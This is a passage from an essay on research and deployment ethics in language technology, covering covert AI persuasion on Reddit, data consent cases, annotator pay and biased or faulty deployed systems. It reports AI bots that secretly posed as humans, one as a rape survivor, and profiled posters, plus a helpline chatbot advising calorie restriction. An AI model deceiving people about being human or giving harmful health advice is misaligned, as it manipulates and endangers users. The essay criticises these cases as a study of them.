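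Even an important question doesn't justify an experiment that can't answer it. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, thought the quality of the project "more than dubious" and said that "bad science is bad ethics". The moderators objected that the mixture of models made the results hard to interpret. Forum members also asked how the team knew that the other accounts belonged to people.

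The researchers also claimed that telling people would have spoiled the study. Real propagandists don't announce themselves, they argued, so "an unaware setting was necessary". Labelling each comment "written by AI" would certainly have ruined the experiment, but that was not the only alternative to complete secrecy.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to take part in a study but learned only at the end that the chatbots they talked to had hidden incentives. An IRB approved this as authorised deception, and the researchers avoided extreme or illegal topics. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the researchers submitted machine-written papers to a scientific workshop with the organisers' cooperation. They told the reviewers that a few submissions were written by AI, without saying which, and let them opt out.

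A forum could do something similar by announcing that some accounts would be bots for the next few months. Users would then be warier, so the results would probably understate the effect of a secret campaign, which is a modest drawback. OpenAI had avoided posting by testing its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview data, but this method can't measure how the people who held the opinions would react.

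Researchers have since answered much of the Zurich team's question without secretly entering a forum. Everyone in the three studies of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gave informed consent. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI was reliably more persuasive than experts, including world championship debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. These studies did not reproduce a debate between unsuspecting strangers, but they did show that AI can out-argue people.

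The Zurich researchers could at least have asked the moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the forum gladly helps researchers, especially those who get in touch first. The moderators say they would have refused this experiment, which is partly why getting permission was impractical. Their permission wouldn't have amounted to consent from each poster, but it would have respected the rules under which people were posting.

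A reader commenting on the same article suggested another way, borrowing from the philosopher Sissela Bok. Researchers could ask a community whether it would accept secret experiments of a certain kind and, if it agreed, not disclose the details of each one. The reader expected r/changemyview to refuse that too.

The researchers also claimed that the experiment did little harm. They had checked every comment and said that none advocated a harmful position. The bots posted 10 to 15 comments a day, compared with about 7,000 on r/changemyview as a whole. Their best point is that the posters had asked strangers to argue against their views, but the posters hadn't agreed to have a model guess their ethnicity or to confide in a bot posing as a rape survivor.

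Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, disagreed that this was low risk and pointed to the forum's reaction as evidence of harm. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had given up most other social media because of its toxicity, said he felt violated. Sara Gilbert of Cornell was more concerned about the forum, which may not survive as a place for debate if members can't trust that they are talking to people. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly argue that research ethics generally concentrates on individual consent and can miss harm to a community.

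Nobody measured any of this harm, and the team's checks couldn't have ruled it out, because reading a comment before posting it doesn't reveal how a person who has been raped will react to an invented account of rape. Much of the distress came only when users learned of the experiment, but the researchers had always planned to tell them, so that distress was foreseeable. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article replied that the users' trust had been misplaced to begin with. Perhaps it was, since others could easily run bots there too, but that is a reason to warn people, which the team could have done months earlier.

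Under the Common Rule, a reasonable committee might accept that the risk was minimal. It would have more trouble finding that asking for permission was impracticable, or that secretly profiling people left their rights intact. Only a committee can grant a waiver of consent, but the researchers in effect granted one to themselves, even though Zurich's committee had asked for as much disclosure as possible.

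### Facebook, Koko and Crisis Text Line

Several scholars compared the experiment with Facebook's study of "emotional contagion", which caused an outcry in 2014. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the News Feeds of nearly 690,000 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Software classified the posts by checking for words on a list, and a single positive word made a post positive, so "not happy" could count as happy. Measured the same way, users' own posts shifted very slightly toward the tone of what they saw. The published paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, though hardly anyone could have guessed from the policy that the company would try to alter their mood. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

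Fiesler told The Atlantic that Facebook's study was not nearly as bad as the Zurich one. Facebook's users saw real posts by real friends, and the company was already choosing which ones to show. The Zurich bots made up life stories and used them in replies to individuals. But Facebook's study was worse in that it altered what hundreds of times as many people saw, and those people, unlike posters on r/changemyview, hadn't invited anyone to influence them.

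The dispute over Koko was about whether people knew a machine had helped write the messages they received. Koko is a nonprofit service on which people describe a problem anonymously and other users write back with support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had let helpers use replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, in about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages higher than those people wrote alone. But Morris added that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, which sounded as if Koko had kept this from them at first. After people responded angrily, he said that the feature was optional and that everyone had known about it.

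If that is right, Koko's trial was much less deceptive than the Zurich experiment, and a person read and sent each message. But a helper's decision to use GPT-3 didn't mean the recipient had agreed to receive its words. Someone asking for support at a bad moment is also in a poor position to study a notice about how the service works. The Common Rule generally doesn't cover private organisations that take no federal research money, so a service like Koko can often decide for itself how much to explain.

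Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. It shared records of these conversations, with identifying details removed, with Loris, a for-profit company that made customer-service software. People who contacted the line had formally agreed to this, because they received a link to terms of service explaining how it could share their data. The arrangement ended in 2022 because of public anger. Wilson treats the case as a mismatch of ethical expectations.

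Unlike the Zurich researchers, Crisis Text Line disclosed what it was doing. But a suicidal teenager is unlikely to follow a link and read the terms, and if she did, she could refuse them only by going without that help. She also couldn't easily withdraw later, because it is hard to find and remove one person's messages once the names are gone.

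## Taking text and using annotators' labour

People who texted Crisis Text Line at least received a link to its terms. Most people whose writing is used in a language system don't receive even that, because the researcher works from a file and never contacts them. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics Whitepaper*, object to calling such a file "raw" data because the term treats text as a natural resource, when the collector has already removed it from its context. Annotators are easier to find but almost as easy to overlook, because the researcher sees their work as one more column in the file.

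### Public text and permission to use it

The fact that a text is public does not settle whether researchers may use it, though people who defend a dataset often cite it. Suppose a widow describes her husband's last weeks on an open forum for bereaved people. Her post is public in that anyone can read it. By accepting the forum's terms, she probably gave its owner a licence to display the post, but that licence does not permit a researcher to copy it. Copyright exceptions may still allow the copying, though data protection law can restrict the use of personal details even where copyright does not. She expected other bereaved people to read her post, and perhaps nobody else. A researcher could comply with the law and satisfy the forum's owner, yet still do something with her post that would horrify her.

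Licences often permit less than the people relying on them assume. In South Korea, copyright holders sued the company Woongjin and a subsidiary over works added without permission to a national language corpus, a public project to build AI training data. The copyright holders won twice, according to BizHankook's *National Institute of Korean Language 'Corpus' Project Copyright Lawsuit*. A right to publish and distribute e-books did not cover adding the works to the corpus.

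Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, set out principles that they think NLP researchers broadly accept. Researchers should respect copyright and the terms of service of the sites they collect from, protect people's privacy, tell people what data is being collected and why, and make their experiments reproducible. They should also do no harm, which includes recording whose language a dataset represents and considering who might misuse it.

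These principles can be hard to follow. A platform may change its terms between the day a researcher collects the data and the day she publishes it, and there is no simple answer to which version applies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for, with some allowances for research. Consent is one of several lawful bases for using such data. Rogers and colleagues think a company training a commercial model on text from the web could rely only on another basis, its "legitimate interest", which has to outweigh the interests of the people in the data.

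Removing names from online text often fails to hide who wrote it, because anyone can paste a long sentence into a search engine and find its author.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to think about what writers expect. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy is the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than secrecy or control over information.

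A description of an information flow names the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence, for payment or under a court order. A change in any of these five can break the norm. If a patient tells her doctor about her depression, he can tell a specialist without violating her privacy, but he violates it if he tells her employer the same thing.

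A new flow of information that breaks a norm is presumed wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it. A doctor who reports a case of tuberculosis to the health authorities passes on a confidence, but the report protects other people and serves the purposes of medicine. If such reasons didn't count, the theory would justify whatever people are used to. The theory still has two weaknesses, because someone has to decide which setting a case belongs to, and a new setting may not have settled norms yet.

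### Iruda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that collected people's conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. Science of Love analysed a couple's messages to judge how they felt about each other. The company then used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. Iruda's replies came from a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties, so a stranger chatting with it could receive a sentence that a woman had written to her boyfriend.

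Scatter Lab argued in its defence that the apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development". In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator ruled that this was not explicit consent, because nobody reading the phrase would expect a chatbot built from their messages. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents per user) for eight violations. The regulator's chairman said that even the experts had disagreed about the case.

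Contextual integrity leads to the same conclusion more easily. Users sent intimate messages to a company so that it could analyse their relationship, and the company exposed them to a new audience. The theory also draws attention to the other people in these conversations, whom the argument over the terms leaves out. The boyfriend may never have installed the app, and if so, no wording in the terms could have obtained his consent.

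Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had already decided to discard Iruda's database and model once the investigations ended, but users still sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court on 12 June 2025 rejected the company's arguments that it had adequately disguised people's identities and that the training was "scientific research", which would not have required consent. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) per affected user. The following month, Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the company had appealed. Even the lowest award is several hundred times the regulator's penalty per user, though only people who sued can collect it.

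### A million Bluesky posts

Posts on the social network Bluesky are public, and the company provides a feed that lets developers read all of them as they appear. In November 2024, 404 Media reported that Daniel van Strien had collected a million posts from this feed and published them on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models and datasets where he worked. The dataset included identifiers for the posts' accounts. Many users were furious, and some had joined Bluesky to get away from a rival network that trained AI on their writing. Van Strien soon withdrew the dataset and apologised, saying that it had violated principles of transparency and consent. Other people then uploaded much larger datasets of Bluesky posts.

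The answer under contextual integrity is less certain here. The posts had no intended recipient, and Bluesky's openness was one of its selling points. Users presumably accepted that strangers would build search tools and custom feeds from their posts. But someone who posts a joke or a complaint expects to be able to delete it, and deleting the post doesn't remove it from a downloadable copy. Bluesky had also said earlier that month that it would not train generative AI on users' posts. That promise bound only Bluesky, but users could reasonably take some comfort from it.

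The norms were unsettled, so it makes sense to ask how much delay a more considerate approach would have caused. Van Strien could have announced the plan, left out the account identifiers and let people opt out, which would have taken a few more weeks. These steps would have addressed most of the complaint without giving up the research.

But users found out only because he shared the data openly. A company that collects the same posts and keeps them private gets no angry replies. If researchers get into trouble for publishing datasets, some will learn to be secretive, which is worse for the people in the data. In 2025 Bluesky proposed account settings that would let users state whether they allow uses such as AI training. Scrapers can ignore these settings, but researchers would at least know what each person wants.

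### Pirated books

Authors object to the use of their books for a different reason. A novelist wants strangers to read her novel, which usually contains nothing private, but she objects to a company using it without paying her, perhaps to build something that competes with her.

According to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, the court found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded over seven million books from pirate sites and scanned millions more that it had bought in print. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on "fair use", the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) quotes the judge as ruling that training on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", and that scanning the purchased copies was also fair use, but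 that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent library.

The parties settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had filed claims for 91% of the books. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). In November the Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site announced that a first instalment of about 70% of each award should go out later that month.

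This was the largest known copyright recovery, but it leaves much of the authors' complaint unresolved. The settlement covers books amounting to about 7% of the seven million downloads. Some downloads were duplicates, and the settlement was limited to books registered with the US Copyright Office, where many foreign authors never register their work. It also compensates authors only for pirated copies. If Anthropic bought a second-hand copy of a novel and scanned it, the author gets nothing for that copy, although the model may have learned just as much from it.

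Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that these authors had brought no evidence of harm to the market for their books. The decision therefore doesn't prevent other authors from winning if they bring such evidence.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct AI start-up. Ross had used the short case summaries on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to develop a competing search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court specified that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The court refused a rehearing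 on 2 December, and Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

A larger test is close in Manhattan, where a dozen or so cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are now before one judge, Sidney Stein. In November, Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, explains that the companies say their models learn from works without reproducing them, while publishers say the copying yields products that compete with theirs. Both sides in the authors' case had finished their written arguments by late November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

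Contextual integrity is a theory about personal information, so it is of little help here. If it were extended to books, one might argue that authors release their work on the understanding that readers will buy or borrow it, and that piracy breaks this norm. Judging whether training also breaks it would require deciding what authors are owed when a machine learns from their work, and the courts have so far answered a narrower question about copying and markets.

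### Who can speak for a language

The claims in the cases so far belong to individuals, but some communities claim a collective say over recordings of their language. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences. About 2,500 people gave it more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and it used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. It turned down companies that wanted the data. Te Hiku describes itself as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner, and its licence permits only uses that benefit Māori.

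OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, in 2022. The training data included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Keoni Mahelona and colleagues at Te Hiku responded with an essay titled *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023). They asked who had given OpenAI the right to use this speech and who would profit from it. For much of the twentieth century New Zealand's schools punished children for speaking Māori, so the descendants of those children have reason to be bitter about a foreign company selling them tools made from what survived. (The figure of 1,381 hours may be too high. OpenAI's own paper admits that most of its supposedly Welsh translation data was really English.)

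One objection is that nobody owns a language. A Māori speaker who puts a video online under an open licence has made her own choice, and it isn't obvious that a broadcaster may overrule her. Refusing to share data also leaves a language with worse tools, the neglect that Hovy and Spruit complained about. Te Hiku's best answer is that it built the tools itself. Its claim is strongest for the recordings it collected, because 2,500 people contributed them on the understanding that Māori would control their use, and that promise holds whether or not anyone can own a language.

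Ungless and colleagues think NLP can learn from the wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, which holds that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. Even without resolving the philosophical questions, a research team can act on this by asking a community's permission before collecting any data and accepting a refusal.

### Sharing data and protecting people

Rogers and colleagues explain why sharing less data is not a straightforward response to these cases. Other scientists can check a result only if they have the data, so reproducibility favours sharing as much as possible, while copyright, privacy and the duty to avoid harm favour sharing less.

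Compromises between users' privacy and researchers' needs often satisfy neither side fully. Twitter allowed researchers to distribute only the identification numbers of posts, so others had to download the posts again. A user who deleted a post removed it from future copies of the dataset, which was about the most control anyone could give her. But the dataset shrank every year, so nobody could repeat an experiment exactly, and nobody could anonymise it because each number led to the post's author. Anonymising the text instead would have removed information, often the information that made the data useful.

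Withholding data can hurt people too. Rogers and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, most of which keep patients' records private. This protects the patients but prevents researchers from combining trials in ways that could save other patients' lives. They conclude that no clear solution follows from the principles alone. Fields therefore differ, with researchers on medical text leaning towards privacy and those closer to machine learning towards reproducibility.

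Scatter Lab's case shows what can go wrong with the second approach. From October 2019 it published AI models on GitHub, a practice that a reviewer who values reproducibility would normally welcome. The release included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that revealed first names, places and relationships.

Rogers and colleagues also identify a loophole. European researchers can sometimes use personal data on easier terms because their work serves the public interest. If they then release the data or a model under a licence that allows commercial use, a company benefits from an exemption it couldn't have claimed itself. Part of their remedy is a checklist for authors, which conferences later drew on for their review process. A team can also keep the data on its own servers and let other researchers apply to use it. This works for medical records, but somebody has to pay for it and judge the applications,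 and researchers at poorer institutions may find it harder to get access.

### Annotators' pay

Unlike most people whose writing is used for training, annotators agree to take part, so the main issue is the terms of their work. Paying by the item makes the hourly wage hard to see. Suppose a researcher pays 20 cents per comment and expects each label to take 90 seconds. At that pace, a worker labels 40 comments an hour and earns $8, a little above the American federal minimum wage of $7.25.

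The worker earns that wage only if tasks arrive without a pause and the researcher accepts every label. If she spends a quarter of her time looking for tasks, she labels 30 comments an hour and earns $6. If the researcher also rejects 5% of her labels, she earns $5.70, and he would have to offer about 28 cents a comment to pay her $8. He may also have timed himself on comments he already knew. If she needs two minutes for each comment, with the same searching and rejections, she earns less than $4.30 an hour at 20 cents a comment.

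*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), by Kotaro Hara and colleagues, measured what 2,676 workers earned from 3.8 million tasks on Amazon's crowdwork platform, counting time spent searching for tasks and on work that earned nothing. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25. The average employer paid over $11 an hour, but those who paid less posted far more of the work. Employers could therefore truthfully say that they paid decently while most workers earned very little. Conditions may have changed since 2018.

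Some workers live where $2 buys more, and many choose this work over worse alternatives. Those are reasons not to abolish the work, but they don't excuse an employer who could easily pay more, or one who rejects good work and keeps the labels.

### Reading the worst of the internet

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI needed labelled examples of toxic text to train software to recognise it. Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, a company whose staff in Kenya read and labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour before tax. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs.

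Workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages, some over 1,000 words long, in a nine-hour shift. That works out to two to four minutes and about 5 to 12 cents per passage. Sama disputed this, saying that workers were expected to label 70 passages a shift and could earn up to $3.74 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They said their counselling sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama said that staff could see therapists individually or in groups.

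Someone probably had to read such text to keep it from users, and the filter has presumably spared many people from it. A consequentialist could defend the work on those grounds, but not the conditions. Lower quotas, better counselling and higher wages would have added little to OpenAI's costs, since Time put the contracts at about $200,000 in total. The workers' agreement is not enough to justify the conditions either, because it is hard to predict how months of reading about child abuse will affect you, and leaving is even harder when you need the wage. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, after a dispute over a separate image project, and some of the workers then lost their jobs.

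Four people who had worked on the project petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023, and in early 2025 Kenyan annotators launched the Data Labelers Association to press for better pay and conditions. In the United States, contractors sued the data company Scale AI in January 2025, alleging that it had made them write and assess disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without protecting their mental health.

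Better-qualified annotators have also had disputes with their employers. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved answers from Google's AI products, amid a fight over pay and conditions. Many had advanced degrees. Raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google replied that the raters' employers were responsible for their working conditions, much as OpenAI had said that Sama was responsible for its workers' pay and mental health. That may be legally correct, but the companies that commission the labels decide how much to spend on them and what the annotators have to read.

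## Harm done by deployed language systems

A language system can hurt people even if the company that released it obtained every text lawfully and paid its annotators well. Some systems work much worse for one group than for another, and members of the worse-served group may never learn that other people get better results. Other systems usually work well but occasionally produce false or dangerous text, which matters most when the user is a patient or a troubled teenager.

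### Why speech recognition fails some speakers

A speech recogniser learns which sounds usually go with which words from recordings paired with transcripts. If a word's pronunciation was rare in those recordings, the recogniser is likely to mistake it for another word. Speakers of African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation, often drop the last consonant of a word like "cold", so that it sounds like "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites an earlier study in which this dialect feature caused recognition errors more often than any other. Training alone won't fix the problem, because correctly recognising a dialect that is rare in the recordings barely reduces the total number of errors.

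The standard measure of these mistakes is the word error rate (WER). A researcher compares the machine's transcript with a careful human one and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). Dividing by the number of words in the human transcript (N) gives the rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a patient says "my mother had a bad cold and stayed home today" and a speech recognition system writes "my mother had bad coal and stayed at home today", the system has deleted "a", replaced "cold" with "coal" and inserted "at". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. WER treats all words alike, so losing "a" counts as much as losing the "not" in "do not resuscitate".

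Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five services had error rates nearly twice as high for Black speakers. The practical difference is larger than these averages suggest. If a transcript is useless once more than half its words are wrong, the services produced useless transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

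Speech recognisers at the time combined a language model with an acoustic model, which matches sounds to words. Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether the language model caused the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. They couldn't inspect the commercial language models, so they used public ones such as GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Some of the Black speakers' constructions were much harder to predict ("he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor"), but on average their words were slightly easier to predict than the white speakers'. The gap in error rates was also just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggested that the acoustic models were the cause.

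The white speakers in the study all lived in California, the Black speakers lived in the east, and a different project recorded each group. Regional accents or microphones might therefore explain part of the gap, and comparing identical phrases doesn't rule that out. But among the Black speakers, errors were also more common for those who used more features of the dialect. In Rochester, New York, where speakers used few of them, the median error rate was 20%, close to the Californian figures.

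Later studies have found smaller gaps in absolute terms. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial services on speakers who were all from the Pacific Northwest, so the groups did not differ by region. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable models on 26,470 recordings of Americans reading the same sentences aloud. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group.

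| Study | Systems | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koenecke and colleagues | Average of five commercial services | 35% | 19% |
| *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* | Average of four commercial services | 20% | 15% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 8.5% | 2.8% |

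Only the last two rows are directly comparable, since a prompt read aloud is much easier to transcribe than an interview. Those two rows show why one number isn't enough. Black speakers got their best results from the Qwen model, but it also had the widest relative gap, making three times as many errors for them as for white speakers. Someone dictating a shopping list cares only about her own error rate, but a job applicant whose recorded interview will be transcribed and ranked by software also has reason to care about the error rates for other applicants. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate and the relative gap. They had also suspected that newer recognisers built around a large language model would widen the racial gap, because such models learn mainly from standard written English, but found that they didn't.

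A poor transcript is better than none for video captions that nobody would otherwise have written, but this is less true where software replaces a person who would have understood. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, studied conversations between nurses and patients in home healthcare. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that one Amazon service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Transcripts with either error rate are too poor to base care on. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors also made African American users feel like outsiders.

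The five companies could have found the problem during evaluation by testing on a few hours of African American English and calculating the error rate separately. They had some warning, since Rachael Tatman had reported in 2017 that YouTube's automatic captions did worse for some dialects. Yet *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares known AI incidents with what companies disclosed, lists this as a risk that the five did not disclose before or after the 2020 study. The gap is well established, but it is unknown how often it has led to someone losing a job or getting the wrong treatment.

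### Prejudice against a dialect

A language model can understand a dialect and still judge its speakers unfairly. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by adapting the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English, or versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. One text might contain "he be working late" and the other "he is usually working late".

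In tests, language models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "dirty" and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of other defendants. When asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. That training had evidently removed insults from answers about race but not the association with dialect.

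The training data may be part of the cause. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and the filters that clean those datasets remove it disproportionately. Alignment can add to the problem, because the programs that score a model's answers during training often give higher scores to standard English.

Dialect prejudice has persisted through several generations of models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgments relevant to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. The stereotypes differed by dialect, so the models were responding to more than nonstandard grammar. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies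 Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew when models compared two writers directly. This is worrying because a landlord or recruiter might use a model to choose between applicants.

These experiments used invented decisions, so they don't measure how many real applicants have lost out. But they show that a developer who tests only with explicit mentions of race would get a falsely reassuring result. Developers had reason to look further before GPT-4 appeared in 2023, because Maarten Sap and colleagues had shown in 2019 that software for detecting offensive language wrongly flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets.

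### Students accused of using AI

Schools and universities use detectors to decide whether a student wrote an essay or had a chatbot write it. Many early detectors treated low perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text easy to predict, as a sign of machine writing, because text from one language model tends to be easy for another to predict. But people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which are also easy to predict, so these detectors could mistake their work for a chatbot's.

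*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average fell to 11.6%, so using a chatbot could help a student avoid an accusation.

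The study's sample was small, and its detectors were from 2023. Turnitin, whose widely used detector was not in the study, later reported wrongly flagging about 1.4% of texts by English learners and 1.3% of texts by native speakers, among texts of at least 300 words. If that is right, the gap between the groups nearly disappears at that length, but a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would still accuse well over 100 students of cheating. Those students would have no obvious way to prove that they wrote their own sentences.

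Developers would have found that AI-text detectors are unfair to second-language writers if they had included these writers, who are common at universities, in their evaluations. The more basic problem is how the task is defined, since a prediction that a text is machine-written is weak evidence of misconduct. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### Tessa and the eating disorder helpline

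In the spring of 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it would close its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionise. It planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. NEDA said Tessa was not meant to replace the helpline, and that the helpline had become too busy and too great a legal risk.

Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. University researchers had designed it to take users through a short prevention programme with prewritten replies. In a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The researchers had also reviewed tens of thousands of users' messages and found that Tessa sometimes answered harmful statements with encouragement.

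In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot. It advised her to count calories, eat fewer than she burned and weigh herself every week, all of which can worsen an eating disorder. A NEDA official first called her account a lie. NEDA took Tessa offline after Maxwell produced screenshots and a psychologist got similar answers.

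Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI, which could compose new replies instead of choosing from approved ones. Cass said its contract with NEDA allowed the upgrade, but NEDA said it had not known about the change and would not have approved it. The system that advised Maxwell was not the one tested in the trial, so the trial provided little evidence of its safety. Someone could have caught the problem by asking the upgraded version for weight-loss help before patients used it. The bad advice is well documented, though no one has shown that it made a particular person ill.

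### Invented words in medical notes

Whisper, the OpenAI speech recogniser that Te Hiku criticised, sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. Like a language model, it predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. During a pause, no speech constrains the prediction, so it may continue with plausible text.

*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested the speech recognition system Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained wholly invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful in some way, such as by describing violence. Inventions were more common for people with aphasia, who pause more.

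How often speech recognisers insert words that weren't spoken also depends on accent. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken in recordings of Indian-accented English, compared with fewer than one for American accents. Most of the insertions were repetitions or small grammatical words, but 9.3% of them changed the meaning. In one case, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Large-v3 did worse than a smaller, earlier model. The five recognisers built on a pretrained large language model inserted fewer than 3.1 words per 100 on the same recordings.

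An Associated Press investigation in October 2024 reported that hospitals were using Whisper to write up medical visits. The company Nabla said more than 30,000 clinicians used the tool it had built on Whisper. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to check and approve each note. But it deleted the recordings, which it said was to keep patients' data safe, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in a note could not listen to the original.

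When OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, it warned that transcripts might contain words nobody had spoken and advised against using the model in high-risk settings. Responsibility then passed to the companies that built medical tools on it. They could have tested those tools on real consultations, including the pauses, before selling them. The investigation did not identify any patient injured by an invented sentence, but such injuries would be hard to find once the recordings were gone.

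### Character.AI and the deaths of young users

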